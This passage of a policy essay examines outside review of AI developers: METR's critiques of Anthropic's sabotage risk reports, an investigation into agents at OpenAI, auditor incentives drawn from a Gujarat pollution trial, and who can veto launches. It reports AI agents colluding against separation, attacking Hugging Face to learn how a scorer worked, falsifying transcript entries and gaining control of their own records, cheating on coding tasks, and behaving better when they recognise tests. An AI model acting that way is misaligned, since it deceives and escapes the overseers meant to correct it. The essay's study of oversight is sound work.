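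The exchange also shows how outsiders make mistakes. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because the software presented the tools in an unfamiliar way. The software also discarded o3's hidden reasoning between steps, so Bowman and colleagues may have underestimated how well o3 could carry out sabotage. In one of OpenAI's tests, Claude matched o3 only after the researchers allowed for the automatic grader's errors. An internal team that knew the model well would probably have noticed such problems sooner.

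There is no sign that either company used the exercise to make its rival look bad. Both knew that each would soon publish results about the other's models, which may have kept them fair or made them too polite. Anthropic expects such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with the training data of its successors. It concludes that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible.

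METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report and a review by an internal Anthropic team, and asked for further evidence in writing and in calls. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing suspicious things in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to leave those things out.

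Anthropic at first indicated that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated and found evidence that it might not have been negligible. The company then revised parts of its report. This is one of the clearest cases in which a review brought out a fact the developer had got wrong. But Anthropic's staff found the evidence in the company's own records, and METR could not have found it without them. An internal review was under way at the same time, and we can't know whether it would have led to the same question.

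METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might pursue a harmful aim almost by instinct, without ever writing it down, although METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, including a few new ones, after Anthropic had dealt with many of the original points.

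Some of the checking was limited. METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to find out whether theirs would match. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model.

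METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examines the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received that report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objections were that Anthropic had little evidence to show what the model couldn't do, and that Anthropic's tests for harmful goals might not be sensitive enough.

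To support the second objection, METR listed misbehaviour from several sources, including some that Anthropic's tests had not caught. In METR's own programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR had not run or checked the two models in the same way. Other researchers saw Opus 4.6 behave deceptively in a simulated business. None of this was severe, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's tests had also missed something worse. It said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the tests.

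Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, which allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic had argued that harmful goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR replied that earlier stages of training could also produce them. METR was correcting the reasoning and did not show that Opus 4.6 had such goals.

Anthropic also told METR, unprompted, that one set of experiments had methodological flaws that probably made the model look more capable of hidden sabotage than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

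METR adds that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of an unreleased model have no such evidence, even though internal use may pose the greatest danger.

### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was most critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research and development. The company's usual tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

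METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why Anthropic's survey of its employees is weak evidence. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result as if they had all put it at 1%. A 45% chance of such a capability would hardly support a finding that the risk is very low.

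Five of the 16 had first given higher answers. Three thought a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and four then said the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic judged that this person had been "clearly answering something different" and still reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the high answers is the same mistake Kestrel's developer makes when it checks only its alarming test scores.

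Employees read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous capability in or out, and the crucial table was about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might nudge people towards reassuring answers. Its own experiments on programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work. The argument also covered only full automation, but AI progress could still accelerate dangerously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the direction of research.

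METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been the only evidence. It still agreed with the conclusion because its own measurements showed that Opus 4.6 lacked the necessary abilities, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating an important field. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the fifth employee.

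Anthropic already had that employee's answer on file, but it had missed, or thought unimportant, that its summary gave readers the wrong impression. METR was also misled at first. It wrote in its March review that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, and learned otherwise only after Anthropic sent more details for the later review. Independent reviewers who work from a developer's summary can repeat the developer's mistake, so a second look at better records may be more useful than a second reviewer with the same summary.

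Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review. It did not veto or redact the May review, even though it was unflattering. The veto power may still have affected what METR chose to include, but it did not keep serious criticism from the public.

### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally. Each company gave METR access to models and private information about how it used and monitored them and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public details it would allow METR to publish, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have begun to operate in small groups without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such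 operations very hard to stop.

The companies had no right to approve the public text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without the public learning of it. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. Since the individual reports are private, outsiders can't tell what any of the four companies learned from taking part.

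Two exercises tested the companies' internal monitoring. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR's *Updates* lists the result as "several novel vulnerabilities", and the summer pilot at OpenAI also found a number of them. These findings are good evidence that developers had missed something, because a company has strong reasons to fix a weakness it knows about, and its engineers can check a reported one themselves. Anthropic's staff might have found the same weaknesses eventually, but until then the company would have trusted its monitoring more than it should have.

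### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and Hugging Face already knew about the attack on Hugging Face when OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood onto its premises on 29 July 2026. Their task was to explain what the AI agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about events up to 13 July. Its scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident.

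On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. This search would tend to miss agents that had heard of the attack and stayed away. On the last visit, they received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the shared message board where agents had planned the attack. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

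Outside reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received test tasks that were accidentally impossible and had looked for another way to pass. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive.

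These facts were new to the public but may not have been new to OpenAI. The company was investigating at the same time, and its report drew partly on the visitors' work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the visitors, writes in Planned Obsolescence that they started work a week before OpenAI discussed the incident in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Without a dated record of what OpenAI's staff knew, we can't tell which findings they would have reached on their own.

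The extra days improved the report. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word on the message board referred to a phase of a large project. It was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, the report would probably have been published with this mistake.

Six days were far too few for three people to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. AI agents did most of the analysis instead, producing well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and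 deceptive, and a second analysis then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and so did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying about the transcripts, but could not rule it out. Using a model from another company would have removed this worry, though that model might have made just as many ordinary mistakes. The investigators say they could not have done the work in the available time without AI.

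The records were also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained enough control of the system storing the messages that they could feasibly have changed them. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered much, but they could not rule it out.

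The August report gives a good account of what the agents did over six days in July, but much less detail on how they became disposed to do it, which is perhaps its most important gap. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why so many joined in, but training was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents.

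### How well do tests predict behaviour?

Apart from the Hugging Face investigation, these reviews relied heavily on tests, and a model may behave differently in ordinary use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Evaluation gets harder as researchers move from a model to a product built around it, and then to many agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked together to do things none could have done alone, so tests of a single agent might have given little warning.

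A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Suppose Kestrel breaks its instructions in 2% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 tests, a reviewer would see about two violations and report a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. More tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in this estimate without bringing it closer to 2%.

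Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but this may not be enough. METR argued in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to tell tests from real work without reasoning about it in words. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has since warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them, according to NPR.

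Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial situations may have drawn out misbehaviour that would rarely matter in real use. So test results, good or bad, don't prove whether a model is safe.

Short deadlines make these problems worse. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio's evaluation of Astra, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its work. According to the evaluators' AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

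Tests are still among the best evidence available. Alex Mallen of Redwood stresses how hard it is to learn much beyond the exact conditions of a test, but still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of a long-term goal beyond the task at hand. We can be more confident in a conclusion like this when it draws on many tests and incidents rather than one score before a launch.

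### What the record proves

There is stronger evidence that outside reviewers find faults in developers' safety arguments than that they find dangers nobody inside suspected. The best examples of new facts are the vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems and the training pressure on Claude's reasoning. Faulty or incomplete arguments are more common, and METR found them in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's reports. Correcting an argument can matter a great deal even if the conclusion stays the same, because the developer is likely to reuse the argument for its next, more capable model.

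In all three reviews, METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. The simplest explanation is that the conclusion was right, since METR had independent evidence that these models were too limited to cause a catastrophe. But reviewers will no longer be able to rely on such evidence as models improve. Another possibility is that METR was reluctant to contradict a company whose cooperation it needs. In both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report, METR admits that its wish for good relationships influenced some of its decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The May review suggests that any such reluctance has limits, because METR called the evidence inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion.

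The reviews are also an unrepresentative sample. Most concern Anthropic or OpenAI, which agreed to take part and helped decide what reviewers would examine. We can learn almost nothing from them about developers that allow no outside review. Even at Anthropic, an important fault lay outside the scope of METR's review. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's next assessment, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report, so its lack of criticism was not evidence that those sections were sound.

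Developers could make it much easier to judge what reviews add by giving a third party a sealed, dated list of known faults before each review. Anyone with access to both that list and the reviewers' findings could then see which findings were new to the developer and which known faults the reviewers had missed. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many faults neither side had found.

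## Who should choose and pay the reviewers?

An outside reviewer may profit from keeping the developer happy, even though it doesn't profit when a model goes on sale. Suppose Kestrel's developer pays a reviewer $500,000 for each review, and the reviewer hopes for five more contracts. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing them all by 30 percentage points, it costs the reviewer an expected $750,000, which is more than the fee for the current review. As long as the developer is free to hire someone else next time, the reviewer has this incentive even if the developer never asks for a kinder report.

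An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose one. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reviewer that upsets one of them loses a large part of its possible market, and even more if the others hear that it is difficult to work with.

### Conflicts that don't involve a fee

A reviewer that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but they let it use their products without METR paying for all the computing power. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this arrangement and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A group that specialises in unreleased models would have little work if developers stopped sharing them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in The Indian Express' *Behind AI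 industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Individual reviewers may also own shares in the developer or hope to work there. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That rule would stop a former Anthropic employee who kept her shares from reviewing Anthropic, but it would still allow a reviewer with shares in OpenAI, who might gain from a harsh report.

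Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from AI companies, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Readers know about METR's ties only because METR disclosed them. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, but the policy weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs, so it may still allow some of these ties.

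A reviewer can also have reasons to exaggerate risks. If its donors fear an AI catastrophe, alarming findings may help it raise money. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind.

### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The strongest test of these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and most choose and pay a private firm to do it. The firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

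*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable, although the formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

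The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put 233 of them under a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
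3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

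Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, which was less likely to attract the regulator's attention than a suspiciously good result. Auditors under the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of about 80%.

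In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. The reform also made the plants cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

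The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when somebody checks a fifth of the readings. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip some of it. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor.

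It is also uncertain how well the results would carry over to AI. Each pollutant has a legal limit, and a second team can measure it again ten days later. A second team could likewise rerun Kestrel's research test, but it has no instrument for measuring whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some auditors in Gujarat also seem to have made up readings, while there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. If AI evaluators are biased, the bias is more likely to affect how they describe a doubtful result. A reform might do less good there, and its effect would be harder to measure. But the trial is strong evidence that certificates, rotation and the threat of punishment are not enough when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

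### Rating agencies and accountants

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affected ratings. The first examined one agency's ratings of complex debt, and found that the staff who monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-minded staff who issued them. The second compared the ratings that an investor-paid agency and an issuer-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

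In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement that made issuers pay for ratings up front, so an agency had less to lose from giving a low rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign agencies to some securities, but the final law only required a study of the idea, and issuers mostly went on choosing their own raters.

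When the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from other work for Enron as from the audit. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The law also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It gave a committee of the company's board the job of hiring and paying the auditor, which managers had often done. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

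Even after these reforms, a company, or at least its board, still chooses and pays its auditor. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

### Who funds AI reviewers now

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026). In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) lists among its funders the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

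With this money, METR can risk losing a developer's goodwill, but it can't buy access. A developer can also influence a review it doesn't pay for. For example, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

Critics have also questioned where the donors' money comes from. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares, through the grant-makers Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the claim but does not verify it. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient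 Giving's chief executive wrote that they did not go to his organisation. If Bass is right about the money, a harsh report on Anthropic could make one of METR's funders poorer, though METR's staff would not own the shares themselves. That would be a weaker incentive than a fee from Anthropic, but readers should still know about it.

AVERI, which promotes audits and plans to pilot some, has a wider mix of donors. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names eight, including the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on independent verification. He says no donor provides most of the money. Some donors currently work for AI developers, but none of them are executives. The developers give AVERI no cash, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it API credits, which pay for use of their models. Credits are worth less than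 cash because they can't pay salaries, but a group that builds its tools around free credits may find it expensive to lose them.

Accenture, by contrast, is paid directly by Anthropic, the company it is reviewing. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. If Accenture's reviewers found something that put customers off Claude, another part of Accenture could lose sales. NPR reports that the companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention this possible conflict.

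Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A large consulting firm can hire and train many more reviewers than METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic for evaluation work, but it would still have an interest in selling Claude.

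Goodfire's conflict comes from its work rather than its fee. If it suggests a change to OpenAI's training that makes a model appear more honest, and later has to judge whether the model is honest, it will be checking its own advice. For the same reason, the rules adopted after Enron stopped auditors from keeping the books of companies they audited. Goodfire also has private investors, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was one of them in a 2025 funding round. Goodfire's help is still just as useful, but somebody else should assess whether the training it helped with went well.

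### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, evaluators published their letter on the conditions for working inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers signed it that day, about half the eventual total. The signatories call for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, this means at a minimum that frontier companies do not own or govern the evaluator, and that it has no "other significant commercial business with them" and accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

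By any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition about other business. But none of the three conditions would stop a developer from choosing its own reviewer and paying it a flat fee. The letter's minimum is therefore closer to the rules that followed Enron than to the Gujarat reform.

The group behind the letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, has twelve member organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the members are closely tied to industry, to effective altruist donors and to each other. For example, METR board member Rajiv Dattani was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who heads another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

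The signatories and members may also have an interest in the terms. A rule against other commercial business would exclude large consulting firms, which compete with the Forum's members for this work, but not a nonprofit that only does evaluations. The rule is still a good one, because Accenture does have an interest in selling Claude. But Bak-Coleman's objection is a good reason to have someone other than the evaluators decide what counts as independent.

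### Could rival developers review each other?

Most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. A rival's researchers know how such models go wrong and have no reason to be lenient for the sake of a fee, but they may have a reason to be too harsh. Suppose a month's delay costs Kestrel's developer $500 million in sales, and half of those sales go to a rival. If the rival's staff review Kestrel, a doubtful finding that adds a month of testing would bring their employer $250 million in sales.

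The danger is smaller when others can check the finding. If a rival claims that a line in Kestrel's scoring script is wrong, anybody with the script can test the claim. It is much harder to judge a rival's opinion that Kestrel's monitoring is inadequate. Rivals are therefore better suited to looking for specific faults than to recommending whether a project should go ahead.

Developers already fear that nonprofit evaluators will leak valuable secrets, and a rival acting as reviewer could learn them directly. When the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, they protected their secrets by testing only public models, so neither could examine the other's internal systems.

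Regular exchanges could also make rivals too lenient. If two developers review each other every year, each knows that a harsh report may bring one in return, and both suffer if the public distrusts AI companies in general. A coordinator could arrange the reviews in a ring, so that no company reviews its own reviewer, but with so few companies, one that received a harsh review could still easily retaliate later.

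Borrowing individual researchers might work better. A neutral body could pay someone from a rival company for a year and put her on a team with people from elsewhere. She would have to sell her shares, or at least stay out of decisions that affect their value, though she would probably still expect to return to her old employer. Such a team could use some of the rival's skill without putting the rival in charge of the review.

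### Changing who pays and who chooses

The main remedies remove different parts of the developer's influence.

| Remedy | What the developer gives up | What it may still control |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Rewarding a reviewer with fees | Access, jobs, and the choice of reviewer unless the fund makes it |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient reviewer | Access and jobs, and fees if it still pays |
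| Philanthropic funding | Rewarding a reviewer with fees | Choice of reviewer, access and jobs |
| State funding | Rewarding a reviewer with fees | Access, unless the law requires it, and jobs |
| Cooling-off periods | Offering a reviewer a job straight away | Fees, choice of reviewer and access |
| Published contracts | Keeping its terms secret | All of these, but in public view |

Under a pooled levy, all developers pay into one fund, which pays the reviewers. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, an independent nonprofit would run such a fund, with extra money from philanthropy, and select the assessors. The cost of basic reviews shouldn't be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at the lowest level would cost up to $600,000, so 20 audits would cost up to $12 million. Keeping the contributors from controlling the fund would be harder. Although developers compete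 with each other, they might all prefer mild reviews. If contributions are voluntary, the largest contributor can also threaten to leave. A compulsory levy avoids that threat but needs a law.

When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it also said it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, which makes sense for the first reviews. But a developer that benefits from a temporary arrangement has little reason to end it, so a fixed date for moving to pooled funding would make Anthropic's stated preference more convincing.

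A levy changes little if each developer can still pick its favourite reviewer at the fund's expense, which is why a third party would assign reviewers. The idea has some history in AI. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reports that more than 100 experts signed a letter about outside testing in March 2024. The letter asked, among other things, for independent reviewers, instead of the companies, to vet researchers who apply for access.

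The objection to random assignment is that AI reviewers aren't interchangeable. In the Gujarat study, dozens of certified firms all took the same measurements, but a random draw of AI reviewers might send a biosecurity group to examine a training run. The assigning body could instead choose at random among reviewers qualified in the subject. A developer with a good reason to fear a particular reviewer, such as a recent tie to a competitor, could have the right to reject one or two reviewers. This system wouldn't work where only two groups in the world are qualified.

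Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far, and donors can provide money faster than a legislature can pass a law. But many of the groups depend on the same few donors, who may share a view of which dangers matter and may lose interest at the same time. If a donor also holds shares in a developer, the reviewer's income depends indirectly on that developer's success. Reviewers could reduce these problems by limiting how much they take from any one donor and publishing their donors' relevant investments. Even when donors pay, the developer can still choose which of the funded groups to work with.

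State funding would make reviewers independent of developers and donors but more dependent on politics. In autumn 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American models from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The institute had secure public funding, but a foreign government could still decide whether it could test American models. The industry may also lobby the officials who set a reviewer's budget.

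*Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to protect state-funded reviewers with a charter like a central bank's. Governments would set up companies that may work only on safety and may not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. These companies would both design safeguards and certify that they work, so they would have the same conflict of interest as Goodfire. Giving the two jobs to separate companies could avoid this. The proposal also notes that AI developers heavily recruit the best researchers, which would be a problem for any reviewer on a public salary.

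The shortage of qualified people is also the main objection to cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move in either direction between industry and audit work. This would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly reviewer with a job. But the field consists of a few dozen organisations, and several of METR's staff came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. A long waiting period in both directions could leave reviews to people who have never seen how a frontier model is built.

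A narrower rule would exclude fewer qualified reviewers. It could bar a former OpenAI researcher from reviewing OpenAI for two years but let her review other developers if she had sold her OpenAI shares. The shortage of reviewers may also ease as funding grows. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, although it mostly measures how well models do industry tasks rather than judging whether a developer's safety argument is sound.

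Publishing reviewers' contracts is the cheapest remedy and needs no new institution. Readers could see who chose the reviewer, what it was paid, what other business it had with the developer and whether the developer could end the work early. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose their conflicts, and Brundage and colleagues want to make disclosure of financial relationships compulsory. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. A reader who knows that METR shares a building with developers' staff still can't tell whether that softened a report. Publishing contracts would be more useful if developers also published the terms that reviewers had refused, because a reviewer that turns down a bad contract produces no report.

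The best way to copy what worked in Gujarat is probably to combine a levy on all developers, a separate body that assigns reviewers from a qualified list, and a second team that repeats a random sample of their tests. Cooling-off rules and published contracts could address some of the remaining conflicts of interest. Even with all these measures, the developer would still control access. In Gujarat, the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that dislikes its assigned reviewer can refuse to give them access.

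## Who should be able to stop a project?

Even if a reviewer with full access and secure funding finds a serious fault in Kestrel, the launch may still go ahead. What happens depends on whether the reviewer can only advise the developer, can also publish its findings, or can veto the project.

### Advising, publishing and vetoing

Suppose releasing Kestrel now, instead of after two months of repairs, is worth $400 million to its developer. A reviewer finds the fault in the scoring script, concludes that Kestrel is over the danger threshold and recommends waiting.

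If the reviewer can only advise, the developer can still take the $400 million. Advice works best when the developer didn't know about a fault and would want to fix it. Anthropic, for example, revised its sabotage reports after METR commented on them. Engineers may also talk more freely to someone who can't embarrass them or stop their work. But advice is weakest when following it would be expensive. The developer can also announce that experts reviewed Kestrel without saying what they recommended.

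A reviewer's right to publish makes a finding more expensive for the developer to ignore. If a bad report would cost the developer $500 million in sales, the developer does better to wait, and has a reason to repair Kestrel before the reviewer writes anything. If the report would cost only $100 million, the developer goes ahead. The effect therefore depends on how readers respond. Customers who save money with Kestrel may keep using it despite a danger that falls mostly on other people, and many of them can't tell a serious finding from a quibble. Customers also have no influence over a model that is never sold. And a developer that expects a hostile report has a reason to show the next reviewer less.

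A reviewer with a veto can stop a project even if the developer disagrees and no customer cares. A veto also puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received a company's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She withheld approval because she thought the evidence of safety was too weak. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. At first Kelsey had no finding to publish, only doubts about the company's data, so a right to publish would have done much less good than a veto.

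A developer can undermine a veto by preparing for the reviewer's test instead of addressing the danger, for example by training Kestrel on similar tasks. Engineers may also avoid mentioning an odd log entry to someone who could end their project. And a reviewer who can only allow or forbid a project may never dare to forbid it. Once thousands of businesses depend on Kestrel, a ban would certainly do harm, while the harm it is meant to prevent might never happen. A reviewer can more easily use a smaller power, such as forbidding internal use until the monitoring covers every part of the company.

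### Anthropic's promise to pause

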